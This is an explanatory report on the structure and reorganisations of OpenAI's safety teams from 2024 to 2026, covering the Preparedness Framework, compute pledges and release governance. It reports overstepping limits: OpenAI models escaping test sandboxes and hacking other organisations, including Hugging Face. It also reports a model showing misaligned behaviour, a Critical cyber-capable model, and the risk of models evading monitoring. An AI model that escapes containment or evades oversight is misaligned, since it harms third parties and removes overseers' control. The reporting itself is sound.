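# OpenAI's Safety Systems team and the safety reorganizations that began in 2024

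## What did OpenAI's safety teams do before the 2024 changes?

OpenAI began 2024 with three AI safety teams. In May it dissolved Superalignment, which studied how to control AI much smarter than people, and in July it moved the head of Preparedness, its team for catastrophic risks, to other work. According to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024), critics say safety work needs a dedicated team to get its share of resources and a say in decisions, while OpenAI, like Google and Meta, has argued that the work should be spread throughout the company.

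### The division of labour in late 2023

The remaining team, Safety Systems, was responsible for making released models safe to use. In the talk *Preparedness @ OpenAI*, Madry (2023), the MIT professor who then ran Preparedness, described safety as a spectrum. At one end, Safety Systems worked to stop people from exploiting OpenAI's own systems to do harm. At the other end, Superalignment dealt with "bad AIs doing bad things to people". Preparedness covered the middle, "bad people doing bad things with AI".

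Taken literally, two of those descriptions are nearly the same. Someone who gets ChatGPT to write malware is exploiting OpenAI's system and is also a bad person doing a bad thing with AI. The teams differed mostly in timing. Madry wanted Preparedness to track how much AI could help such people as it improved, and to forecast what would come next. OpenAI's diagram of the teams, reproduced in The Decoder's *How OpenAI aims to prevent catastrophic AI risks*, makes more sense if the work is sorted by model. Safety Systems dealt with the models people were already using, Preparedness with the most capable models in development (called frontier models), and Superalignment with superhuman models that did not exist yet. Axios' *OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk* (2023) made the same distinction between current tools and superhuman systems.

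### Safety Systems

Safety Systems' everyday work included protecting users' privacy and keeping language models from giving false information, according to the DeepLearning.AI article *OpenAI Revamps Safety Protocol*. OpenAI described a wider aim in the job advertisement *Software Engineer, AI Safety*, which said the group also develops "new fundamental solutions" for the safe release of OpenAI's most advanced models and of future AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI about as capable as a person in all areas).

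Job advertisements are also the best public guide to the group's sub-teams. They come from different years, so the list below is not a snapshot of 2023:

- Model Safety Research trains models to behave safely. By April 2024 OpenAI was advertising for this team in *Research Scientist, Safety*, and one of the problems it listed was how to enforce detailed safety policies without making a model less helpful or less capable.
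- Safety Reasoning Research improves a model's own understanding of safety and builds moderation models, which sort acceptable content from unacceptable, as OpenAI explained in *Research Engineer/Scientist, Safety Reasoning*.
- Model Policy works out what the rules should be and how to test whether a model can reason about them. In *Model Policy Manager*, a recent advertisement, OpenAI gave its main subjects as catastrophic risk, mental health, teenagers' safety, and safety across media such as images and sound.
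- Safety Engineering builds the internal tools with which the other staff find and fix problems, according to OpenAI's *Software Engineer, Safety Engineering*, also recent.
- Safety Oversight Research looks for ways to detect and reduce both misuse and misalignment (a model pursuing goals its makers did not intend), as OpenAI put it in *Researcher, Safety Oversight*.

Together, the advertisements describe a loop in which policy staff write a rule, researchers train the model to follow it, moderation models and internal tools find cases where it fails, and those cases are used to revise the rule and train the model again.

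Lilian Weng, who built the Safety Systems team, joined OpenAI in 2018 to work on a robotic hand that learned to solve a Rubik's Cube. From 2021 she set up a team for applied AI research, and in 2023, after the release of GPT-4, OpenAI put her in charge of a dedicated safety systems team. The team had grown to more than 80 scientists, researchers and policy experts by the time she left, according to AINews' *OpenAI Loses Key Safety Researcher Lilian Weng Amid Leadership Changes*. In May 2024, OpenAI (2024) listed her as head of Safety Systems among the members of the board's new Safety and Security Committee. In August she became vice president of research and safety.

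She held that post for about three months and left on 15 November 2024. Her farewell post on X did not repeat the public criticism that Superalignment's co-leader Jan Leike had made in May. According to AINews, she said she was ready to "reset and explore something new" and had "extremely high confidence" in the team. She then co-founded Thinking Machines Lab with Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. In July 2026 she returned to OpenAI to work on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI, according to The Next Web's *She left the AI race over her health*.

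Johannes Heidecke headed Safety Systems from 2024 until July 2026, when Saachi Jain became interim head, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*.

The figure of 80 covers only part of OpenAI's safety staff. Zico Kolter, the OpenAI director who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, later said about 200 people worked on safety across the company, according to techyes' *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*. Kolter listed Preparedness, alignment and model policy as groups separate from Safety Systems, although OpenAI's own advertisement for Model Policy describes it as part of Safety Systems. Headcounts for "the safety team" therefore depend a good deal on which groups are counted.

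### Preparedness

OpenAI announced the Preparedness team, led by Madry, in October 2023 in *Frontier risk and preparedness*, a post tied to the UK's AI Safety Summit. A 2025 article in the newsletter Obsolete instead dates the team to December 2023. The *Statement of Aleksander Mądry, Head of Preparedness, OpenAI* (2023), written for a US Senate forum, shows that he was using the title by 6 December. OpenAI published the team's rulebook, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), on 18 December.

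Under the framework, Preparedness tested models for four kinds of danger: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and the ability to act autonomously. Each had four levels, from low to critical. A model reached medium on weapons, for instance, if it gave meaningful help to experts trying to create a known threat. It reached high if it gave that kind of help to anyone with basic training, such as an introductory undergraduate biology course.

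The team scored each model twice, first without safeguards, using prompts and extra training chosen to bring out the worst it could do, and then with safeguards on. OpenAI could release a model only if the second score was medium or lower, and could keep developing it only if that score was high or lower. OpenAI also promised to repeat the tests during training, including whenever a model's effective compute (the computing power used to train it, adjusted for better algorithms) had more than doubled.

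The Preparedness team sent a monthly report to the company's leaders, the board and the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of staff from across OpenAI. The committee recommended what to do, the chief executive or a delegate decided, and the board could reverse the decision. The leaders could also act without the committee.

The framework made Preparedness responsible for measuring risks, but gave it much less of the work of reducing them. The team relied on Safety Systems, Superalignment and the company's security and policy staff for safeguards, and it was supposed to build monitoring for real-world misuse with Safety Systems. Before continuing with a model whose risk score without safeguards was critical, OpenAI required dependable evidence that the model would not begin critically dangerous tasks unless someone told it to. This requirement depended on alignment research, because tests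 of what a model can do cannot by themselves establish what it will do.

### Superalignment and the 20% pledge

OpenAI announced Superalignment on 5 July 2023, a few months before Preparedness. Leike, who was head of alignment, and Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder and the chief scientist, wrote the announcement, *Introducing Superalignment* (2023). Chatbots are usually trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the kind of answer they rate highly. This works only while the raters can tell a good answer from a bad one. Leike and Sutskever expected it to fail for AI much smarter than its raters, and gave themselves four years to solve the problem.

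Their plan was to build an AI system roughly as good at alignment research as a human, then use vast amounts of computing power to have it do the rest. First, they needed a way to train it on tasks that people cannot easily grade. Leike and Sutskever proposed using other AI systems to help with the grading, called scalable oversight, and studying how models apply what they learn on tasks people can check to tasks people cannot. Next, the team would automate the search for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble in the trained system's internal workings. Last, it would deliberately train some misaligned models and see whether its methods caught them.

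This group had about 25 people when OpenAI disbanded it, according to *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024). That is less than a third of the size of Safety Systems when Weng left, but the two counts are six months apart and are weak evidence of the two teams' relative sizes in 2023.

Superalignment became famous for the computing power, or compute, that OpenAI promised it. OpenAI pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem of aligning superintelligence. The percentage applied only to compute secured by July 2023, not to later purchases, so the common shorthand "20% of OpenAI's compute" can overstate the pledge. If the company's compute grew tenfold over the four years, the pledged amount would be 2% of the new total.

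The promise was vaguer about timing. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether it would get 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or perhaps 1% or 2% a year for three years and the bulk in the fourth. These schedules would give a team very different budgets for planning experiments.

OpenAI was also unclear about who would get the compute. It promised it for work on the problem, described the new team as its "chief basic research bet", and said it expected many teams to contribute. On a generous reading, alignment work elsewhere in the company could count towards the 20%. None of these readings would have helped much if the half-dozen people who spoke to Kahn were right that Superalignment never received anything close to the promised share.

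### Deployment safety and long-term alignment

The argument over the 2024 changes is about two kinds of safety work. The first, deployment safety, deals with misuse, unsafe answers and failed safeguards in models that are in use or about to be released. A typical task is building a moderation model. Staff define a category such as incitement to violence, train a model to recognise it, run it on real content and review its mistakes. This can be hard to do well, but a person can judge whether the model classified any single case correctly.

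Long-term alignment is research on making future, more capable AI pursue intended goals when people can no longer check its work. That AI does not exist yet, so in its best-known experiment, from December 2023, the Superalignment team used a weaker AI model to supervise a stronger one, much as people might one day have to supervise AI more capable than themselves. Kahn describes the experiments as successful but reports that a lack of compute held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

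Training a model to follow a written safety policy is the clearest case of a task that belongs to both deployment safety and long-term alignment. For example, a policy might allow a model to explain how nerve agents affect the body but forbid it to explain how to make them. For a chatbot, this training is deployment safety, and OpenAI was hiring for it in Model Safety Research. But getting a model to do what its makers wrote down, in situations they did not foresee, is also the basic problem of alignment. If the same model were given a month-long research project that nobody had time to read through, whether it followed the policy would be a long-term alignment question.

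OpenAI's job advertisements show the same mixture. In one for Safety Oversight Research, part of Safety Systems, OpenAI asks for new research in scalable oversight, the approach that Superalignment's plan began with. In another, for *Technical Lead, Safety Research*, it asks for experience in reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method that Leike and Sutskever expected to stop working.

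How useful the overlap is depends on whether methods that work on today's models will keep working on later ones. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, the blogger TheZvi approved of the three-way split because the best methods for an earlier problem probably won't work on a later one, while a solution to the later problem will only sometimes solve the earlier one too. OpenAI has since leaned toward the opposite view. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, the company wrote that it used to see AGI as a single sudden moment but now sees a series of increasingly useful systems, so the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one. If that is right, much of what Safety Systems does for ChatGPT also lays groundwork for the long term. In 2023, Leike and Sutskever were somewhere in between, since they thought existing alignment techniques would not scale to superintelligence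 but researchers could study many of the problems on the models they already had.

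## Where did Superalignment's work and staff go?

When OpenAI closed Superalignment in May 2024, it moved the team's work and remaining staff into its research organisation. Safety Systems stayed separate, and its head did not report to the head of alignment until July 2026. By then, Superalignment's two leaders and the man OpenAI chose to replace them had all left the company.

### The dissolution in May 2024

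On 14 May 2024 Ilya Sutskever announced that he was leaving OpenAI. In his farewell he said he was "confident that OpenAI will build AGI that is both safe and beneficial", according to Goldman and Kahn (2024), in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*. He had seemed to disappear from the company after November 2023, when the board fired chief executive Sam Altman and then reinstated him. Bloomberg, however, reported that Sutskever left after disagreements with Altman over the pace of AI development, as summarized in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Dissolves ‘Superalignment Team,’ Distributes AI Safety Efforts Across Organization*.

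Jan Leike followed on 15 May, posting "I resigned" on X. Two days later he explained why in a long thread, accusing OpenAI of putting products ahead of safety, according to Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI*. PYMNTS reports that Leike had already struggled to get resources for the team, and that Sutskever's exit finally led him to resign.

On the day of Leike's thread, Wired and other outlets confirmed that the Superalignment team no longer existed. OpenAI said it would integrate the team's work more deeply with its research teams and had begun doing so "weeks ago", Axios reported.

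If the merger began weeks earlier, OpenAI was already taking the team apart when Sutskever and Leike resigned. That complicates the usual story that OpenAI closed the team after they quit. But "weeks ago" is too vague to show whether the merger helped lead them to resign or OpenAI started it because it expected them to leave.

OpenAI gave the alignment work to John Schulman, a cofounder who was then co-lead of post-training, the group that improves models after their initial training. He became scientific lead for alignment. According to a Wired report cited in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Reportedly Dissolves Its Existential AI Risk Team*, the job covered research on the risks of more powerful models.

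The appointment made sense if integration was the aim. Post-training is where a company applies reinforcement learning from human feedback, so Schulman already worked on shaping how models behave. It was also a change of approach, because Leike and Sutskever had set up a separate team in response to the limits of this method.

One theory at the time was that OpenAI's leaders had cut the team's resources because they no longer thought AGI was close. Schulman's appointment doesn't fit this theory well because, as The Decoder pointed out, he thought AGI could come soon. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI researcher, blamed the safety staff, arguing that people who gather around a belief in an "impending Great Evil" grow more extreme until their employer sidelines them.

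No report from that month placed any part of Superalignment in Safety Systems. In late May, OpenAI's list of Safety and Security Committee members gave Schulman's title as head of alignment science, a separate job from Lilian Weng's at Safety Systems. Holmes, writing in The Information two weeks after the resignations, also described the researchers as joining OpenAI's broader research arm, and thought the new structure gave Altman more direct power.

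### Where the staff went

The public record covers only a few of Superalignment's 25 or so people. Leike joined Anthropic, a rival AI company, where he became co-lead of the Alignment Science team, according to PC Gamer's *Shifting corporate priorities, Superalignment, and safeguarding humanity*. Sutskever co-founded the company Safe Superintelligence in June 2024.

For most of the others, public reports mention a departure but no next job, or nothing at all. On 15 May, Fortune (2024) reproduced a post by the AI critic Gary Marcus that named William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, alongside the two leaders, as safety-focused staff who had recently left, but it did not give their next jobs. An August article in Fortune (2024) named more safety researchers who had left, also without saying where they went.

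Some members had already left in the months before the dissolution, according to PYMNTS. OpenAI said it had integrated Superalignment's members into research, but it does not seem to have published a list of those who remained or the teams they joined, so their number is unknown. There could have been twenty researchers who continued much the same projects under new managers, or a handful who soon moved to other work.

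Schulman left for Anthropic in August 2024, less than three months after taking over as OpenAI's head of alignment. His predecessor in that role was already working there. In February 2025, Schulman moved to Thinking Machines Lab, which Mira Murati and Weng had started, according to Obsolete.

Andrea Vallone also later moved to Anthropic from Safety Systems, where Vallone had founded the Model Policy team and spent a year leading research on how a model should respond to users who show signs of emotional dependency or mental illness. In January 2026 The Decoder reported that Vallone had joined Anthropic's alignment team, reporting to Leike. This research was deployment safety at OpenAI, but Anthropic hired Vallone into alignment, so the line between the two kinds of work depends partly on how a company organises its teams.

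### Alignment research after Schulman

OpenAI does not appear to have announced who took over alignment when Schulman left in August 2024. The next leader on record is Mia Glaese, who was vice president of research and head of alignment by July 2026, according to the Wired article *OpenAI’s Head of Safety Is Leaving the Company* (Zeff, 2026). It is unclear when Glaese became head of alignment, and someone else may have held the role after Schulman.

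Summify's undated biography, *Mia Glaese*, describes her as leading the teams for Codex (OpenAI's coding agent), human data and alignment, and collaborating on evaluations of frontier models. Alignment therefore shared a leader with one of OpenAI's main commercial products. This roughly matches OpenAI's May 2024 promise to integrate the work with research. Under Leike and Sutskever, alignment had two leaders and its own team.

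The work continued. In February 2026 OpenAI had a team called Alignment, with its own research blog and open jobs. One job advertisement described the team's aim as getting AI to follow human intent reliably, including when the stakes are high or someone is trying to make it fail. *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* (TechCrunch, 2026) reported that, according to the blog, systems should also avoid catastrophic behaviour and remain controllable. This is close to Superalignment's subject but broader, because it applies to a coding agent in use today as well as to a superhuman AI. The two short recruiting texts don't show how the team divided its time between current and superhuman systems.

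OpenAI moved other teams into research in the same period. In August 2025, chief research officer Mark Chen moved the Model Behavior team into post-training, according to TechCrunch. The team's roughly 14 researchers shaped how models interact with people.

Safety Systems also did its own alignment work. Under Johannes Heidecke, who took over after Weng left, the team worked on model alignment, rule-based rewards and tests for dangerous capabilities, according to The Next Web. In the rule-based method, staff break a policy into simple statements about a model's answer, such as "the refusal does not lecture the user". A second model checks which statements are true of each answer, and the results count towards the score that the first model is trained to raise. Staff can change the first model's behaviour by editing the rules, without collecting new human ratings.

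Superalignment also planned to use AI to help grade AI, but for work that people could not check. With refusals, staff can read the responses themselves and catch the grader's mistakes. Safety Systems' advertisement for research in scalable oversight was closer to Superalignment's subject, but a shared topic does not show that Superalignment's projects or staff moved to Safety Systems.

### AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment

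OpenAI closed two smaller teams between the end of Superalignment and the changes of summer 2026. One was AGI Readiness, led by Miles Brundage, which advised on how prepared the company and the world were for human-level AI. When Brundage resigned in October 2024, OpenAI shut the team and moved its staff elsewhere in the company. PC Gamer reported that Brundage wanted to be an independent voice on AI policy, and that another safety researcher, Rosie Campbell, left later. Because AGI Readiness was an advisory group, its closure is weak evidence of what happened to technical alignment research.

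Mission Alignment is the more confusing case, largely because of its name. Altman announced the team on 25 September 2024, the day Murati said she was leaving, and put Joshua Achiam in charge. OpenAI disbanded it in early 2026, moved its seven employees to other teams and made Achiam "chief futurist", according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* reported that the company called the change routine but could not say exactly where the staff had gone. Achiam resigned that July after nine years at OpenAI.

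The Next Web calls Mission Alignment the successor to Superalignment, and Gizmodo writes more cautiously that it "seems to have been" that. Superalignment was a technical research team, whereas, according to Platformer, OpenAI created Mission Alignment to promote the company's stated mission that AGI should benefit all of humanity.

The dates do not fit well either. OpenAI handed Superalignment's work to Schulman four months before it created Mission Alignment, and it still had a separate Alignment team when it closed Mission Alignment. The TechCrunch article probably added to the confusion by calling Achiam the former head of "OpenAI's Alignment team" shortly after quoting the other team's job advertisement.

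The mistake makes OpenAI appear to have given up on long-term alignment for a second time in early 2026, although the seven-person team it closed then had a different job.

### Safety moves under research in 2026

The bigger change that year began in late March, when Altman told staff that he was giving up direct oversight of the safety and security teams. He wanted to concentrate on raising capital, supply chains and building data centres, according to The Information. Heath (2026) reported in *Why OpenAI killed Sora* that safety moved into Chen's research organisation and security into the scaling organisation run by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

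Chen's role had already officially covered safety for a year. OpenAI's *Leadership updates* (2025) said that as chief research officer Chen would push the frontier "in capability and safety". But that was a broad statement about research, and Altman kept direct oversight of the safety teams until March 2026. Heath's report is also consistent with Chen's reorganisation of those teams in July.

In a memo that Wired saw, Chen said the safety teams would now report to Glaese, whose title became vice president of research and safety. This put alignment research and Safety Systems under the same boss, 26 months after OpenAI dissolved Superalignment. Heidecke told staff the same week that he was leaving. Saachi Jain, who had led safety teams at the company, became interim head of Safety Systems, reporting to Glaese.

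Chen's reason was that OpenAI was training models much faster and had cut the time between releases. As a result, Chen wrote, "we have bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". In a statement to Zeff, Chen added that safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches.

There is a practical case for putting Safety Systems and the researchers under one manager. Suppose Safety Systems finds, a week before a release, that users can persuade a model to ignore its instructions. The lasting fix may be to change how the model was trained, which is up to the researchers. With a month between releases instead of six, two organisations have little time to negotiate over that, and a shared manager can settle it sooner. But short release cycles also leave less time for testing, which a shared manager does not speed up.

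According to Zeff, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in the week of the memo and reported that the model showed concerning forms of misaligned behaviour compared with earlier models. Such behaviour is a problem for both alignment researchers and the people responsible for the release, which is a good argument for having the two groups work closely together. The new structure may or may not give anyone more power to delay such a model.

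Weng had held Glaese's title in 2024, although The Next Web described the position as newly created. The Next Web also described the merger as the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research lead, but in May 2024 OpenAI had moved only Superalignment, which was already a research team, and left Safety Systems where it was. The important moves for Safety Systems came in March and July 2026, when it went from an organisation that Altman oversaw directly to one run by a vice president in research.

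Heidecke's reasons for leaving are not public. Gizmodo considered whether OpenAI was trimming safety procedures to release products faster, and found no direct evidence of it. Many other executives were also leaving, including Altman's deputy, the chief revenue officer and the former chief operating officer, who all left that summer as OpenAI prepared to go public, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). Heidecke's exit alone is therefore weak evidence that the company was turning against safety work.

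The structure in the July memo did not last long. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, Sandhini Agarwal, who had previously led AI safety teams, left that month, and OpenAI also broke up Preparedness at the end of July, though the company disputes the breakup. In mid-August, Axios cited a Wired report that the teams overseeing alignment for OpenAI's most powerful models were in the middle of a messy reorganisation. Those models had just escaped their sandboxes, the closed environments used to contain them during tests, and hacked other organisations' systems.

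## What happened to Preparedness after Aleksander Madry was reassigned?

OpenAI replaced Madry in July 2024 with two people, including Lilian Weng, the head of Safety Systems. Over the next two years it spread the team's work across the company, hired a new head from Anthropic, and then divided the work by type of risk. By August 2026 OpenAI and the Financial Times disagreed about whether a Preparedness team still existed.

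### Madry's move to research

In mid-July 2024 OpenAI told staff that Madry would take a "bigger role within the research organization", working on the fundamentals of AI reasoning. A person who saw the announcement told The Information, which first reported the move, that the new job looked far less prominent than the old one.

Altman then wrote on X that Madry was working on an important research project. He said that Weng and another OpenAI executive, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, were taking over Preparedness "as part of unifying our safety work", according to Kaur and Biswas of Reuters. They also cited The Information's report that OpenAI researcher Tejal Patwardhan would manage much of the team's work.

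Less than a week after the move, a group of Democratic senators wrote to Altman to ask how OpenAI was meeting its public safety commitments, CNBC reported in *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry*. The letter came after the move, so it is unlikely to have been the cause.

OpenAI told CNBC that Madry would still do core safety work. It also claimed that his role had grown, which is plausible because reasoning became central to the company. By April 2025 OpenAI was saying that advances in reasoning let it release better models more often than ever. But that month a former senior employee told a journalist that Madry had at one point been "the only person" in a safety role who was "empowered at all".

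Both accounts could be right, since Madry may have gained influence over research while the safety teams lost their strongest advocate. The word "only" is harder to accept, because it comes from one anonymous person, and Weng ran a larger group and became a vice president the following month. But a big team and a senior title don't necessarily let anyone delay a release, which may be what the former employee meant.

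Superalignment's work had stayed in research when that team ended, but this change moved some of Preparedness's work towards Safety Systems. OpenAI gave part of the responsibility for Preparedness to Weng, the head of Safety Systems. Her group already built many of the safeguards Preparedness relied on, and after July 2024 she was also partly responsible for the tests. This could speed up repairs, but it also gave the person in charge of building the safeguards a say in measuring the danger.

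The move was only partial. Preparedness kept its name and had its own head, Candela, and Weng's involvement ended when she left OpenAI that November.

### The Safety Advisory Group takes over

Candela gave up the job in March 2025, which became public three weeks later through his LinkedIn page. He wrote that he had become an intern on a team working on healthcare applications of AI, 11 years after he last contributed code. An OpenAI spokesperson said Candela had worked closely on the new version of the Preparedness Framework and would "probably be involved in preparedness in some capacity".

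The spokesperson did not name a successor. OpenAI had put all governance of preparedness work under the Safety Advisory Group, the staff committee that reviews risk findings. Sandhini Agarwal, who had been at the company for five years, had led the committee for two months and was "functionally heading up all of the governance work", including deciding which safeguards a model needed. OpenAI had divided the rest of the preparedness work among several teams, which covered areas such as capabilities, evaluations and safeguards.

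By April 2025, Preparedness had no publicly named head and no single place in the organization, more than a year before the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded it. Another former employee described OpenAI's safety procedures as so compartmentalised that it was hard to tell what the company had promised or who was working on it, though the arrangement of Preparedness may have been clear to the people running it.

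### Who decides on a release

OpenAI set out the rules for this arrangement in the second version of its *Preparedness Framework*, published on 15 April 2025. The framework does not mention a Preparedness team. It attributes the testing only to OpenAI and leaves the decisions to the Safety Advisory Group, the company's leadership and the board.

Under version 2, OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It looks for risks of "severe harm", which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model reaches the High threshold if it significantly increases an existing risk of that size, and the Critical threshold if it creates a new kind of threat. In cybersecurity, a Critical model could be one that finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without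 human help.

A decision on releasing a new frontier model goes through these steps:

1. Staff run automated tests, using a version of the model that almost never refuses, to estimate what a determined attacker could get out of it. They send the results to the Safety Advisory Group in a Capabilities Report.
2. The committee decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. It can ask for more evidence first, such as attacks by human experts or laboratory studies by outsiders.
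3. If the model has crossed one, staff write a Safeguards Report on how the harm could happen, what would prevent it and how much risk would remain. The committee can then recommend release, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or call for stronger ones.
4. As under the first version, the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision, which can include accepting the remaining risk.
5. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision and demand information, and the board can still reverse it.

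The Safety Advisory Group therefore has considerable control over what OpenAI concludes about a model, but it cannot block a release. The company's leaders appoint the group's members and chair, normally for a year, and OpenAI stated explicitly that the group has no power to "filibuster". Version 2 also does not require the Safety and Security Committee to approve a release in advance, and on paper only the board can overrule the chief executive.

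OpenAI created the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, less than two weeks after it dissolved Superalignment. The committee's first task was to spend 90 days reviewing OpenAI's safety processes and then advise the board. In *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees*, Morris (2024) described it as a new team with the same charge as the old one, which is misleading because Superalignment did research. Altman was one of the committee's four directors, along with Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman. In September 2024 Zico Kolter became chair and Altman left. This made the committee a more credible check, since Altman had been helping to oversee his own decisions as chief executive.

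The committee also began with five staff members: Madry, Weng, Schulman, the head of security Matt Knight and the chief scientist Jakub Pachocki. Madry, Weng and Schulman, who had been running Preparedness, Safety Systems and alignment respectively, all left the company or changed roles within six months of the committee's creation. By April 2025 only Knight and Pachocki were still in the same or similar jobs. The board's formal powers did not change, but the committee lost the people who knew the safety teams' work best.

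### Did OpenAI disband the team in 2026?

In December 2025, OpenAI advertised for a new head of Preparedness at $550,000 a year, and Altman warned that the job would be stressful, as Rogelberg reported in *OpenAI is hiring a ‘head of preparedness’ with a $550,000 salary* (2025).

In February 2026, OpenAI gave the job to Dylan Scandinaro, who had worked on AI safety at Anthropic. Altman announced the hire on X and called Scandinaro "by far the best candidate". In a post quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety*, Scandinaro wrote of "risks of extreme and even irrecoverable harm" and said there was little time to do the work.

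Scandinaro led Preparedness for about five months. In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, weeks after OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. According to The Next Web, the company described the change as streamlining ahead of its stock market listing. Scandinaro stayed at OpenAI to work on the implications of AI that improves itself.

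On 18 August an OpenAI spokesperson told The Next Web, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team". The spokesperson said the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Saachi Jain, "our head of safety". The Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

Despite the denial, both sides say that OpenAI has divided the work by subject and given each subject to a senior person. They disagree about whether those people and their staff still make up a team. The Financial Times described them as part of existing teams. OpenAI pointed to their shared manager, but its statement did not name a new head of Preparedness or say how many people worked there. The Financial Times seems to be right if a team needs its own leader below the head of safety, but OpenAI is right if a shared subject and manager are enough.

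OpenAI's account also implies that Preparedness had moved closer to Safety Systems than it had been under Weng. Jain had become interim head of Safety Systems in the July merger of safety and research, so the person in charge of safeguards for released models now also managed the leads for catastrophic risks. OpenAI did not say whether the leads' staff formally belonged to Safety Systems.

Splitting the work is sensible in that, as The Next Web pointed out, a central risk team can end up filing warnings and forgetting them, whereas a biologist who works beside the engineers can get a problem fixed. But the split may leave nobody below Jain looking at all the risks together.

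That matters because the three subjects are connected. OpenAI noted in version 2 that a model able to get around its sandboxes and monitoring could undermine its ability to track every other risk. If the cybersecurity lead finds that a model can tamper with the computers OpenAI tests it on, the biology lead needs to be told, because that is a reason to doubt reassuring results from the same machines. Jain could pass on the finding, and so could the Safety Advisory Group, which is supposed to see the results in every category. But Agarwal had left OpenAI in July, and the company does not appear to have said who was chairing the group by then.

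Under version 2, the Safety Advisory Group decided whether a model had reached a critical threshold, and Altman or a delegate decided what to do next. This contradicts The Next Web's further argument that a named team "owned that call" under the old structure. Breaking up Preparedness did not remove a veto, because the team did not have one, but it could still weaken the process, since a committee depends on the people who run its tests.

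### The first Critical model

OpenAI was still using version 2 of the Preparedness Framework when it faced its first Critical model. In May 2026 it had published a separate governance document to meet its legal duties in California and the European Union. In it, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks. The document also covered harmful manipulation, a category close to persuasion, which OpenAI had dropped from the framework a year earlier.

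On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in its model Astra and was pausing internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. It linked the slowdown to Astra and the Hugging Face attack. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI had never before paused any AI development over safety concerns.

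On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model was Critical and declared its safeguards sufficient for release. The company had restarted the large training run four days earlier.

These decisions show where version 2 was unfinished. OpenAI had promised to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. Version 2 gave examples of safeguards only for High, and OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model went beyond that level, but it did not do so. In its 18 August post, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI promised a broader framework but did not include one. Two weeks later, the link to the framework in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still led to the announcement of version 2. OpenAI had in effect worked out its Critical safeguards while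 developing its first Critical model.

Whether OpenAI kept its promise to halt depends on when the promise took effect. Some training and testing of Astra continued in August under the new security rules, which would violate a strict halt. But until 1 September, OpenAI had said only that Astra might be Critical. Version 2 requires extra safeguards during development for a model that OpenAI merely expects to reach that level, and OpenAI added them.

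In 2025, an outside critic's blog post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, had praised version 2 for clearer thinking and for taking seriously the danger of a misaligned model inside the company, but complained that OpenAI had not said how sure it needed to be that its safeguards worked. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, welcomed the update but accused the company of quietly dropping a promise to test models fine-tuned to be better at dangerous tasks. With Astra, OpenAI had to judge for itself what "sufficiently minimize" meant, and version 2 set no figure that anyone else could use to check its judgment.

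Outsiders also cannot tell how well the decision chain worked. OpenAI's three posts about Astra attribute each conclusion only to "we" and do not mention the Safety Advisory Group or the Safety and Security Committee. The committee may have recommended the pause, or Altman may have ordered it without its recommendation. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was already rewriting the framework.

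## Did deployment safety crowd out long-term alignment?

Critics of the reorganizations make three separate complaints: that OpenAI moved people and computing power from long-term alignment to deployment safety, that product launches squeezed both kinds of work, and that safety teams inside the research organisation lack the independence to delay a launch. There is little evidence that OpenAI moved resources in this way, but fairly good evidence that launches squeezed both kinds of work. The complaint about independence is harder to judge, partly because OpenAI's safety teams never had the power to stop a launch themselves.

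### The missing computing power

Superalignment got far less compute than it expected from OpenAI's 20% pledge. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for extra capacity in between. Leaders routinely refused Superalignment's requests, according to Kahn. Bob McGrew, then vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and Mira Murati was among the executives involved in the decisions.

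According to Tech Brew's summary of a 2026 New Yorker investigation, the Superalignment team got about 1% to 2% of OpenAI's computing power, on the oldest hardware, instead of the promised 20%.

Even that does not quite prove that OpenAI broke the pledge, because the company had four years to deliver. If it planned to provide most of the compute in the last year, the team could expect only 1% or 2% at first. But this defence holds only if OpenAI spent the rest on alignment after closing the team, and it does not appear to have published figures showing that it did.

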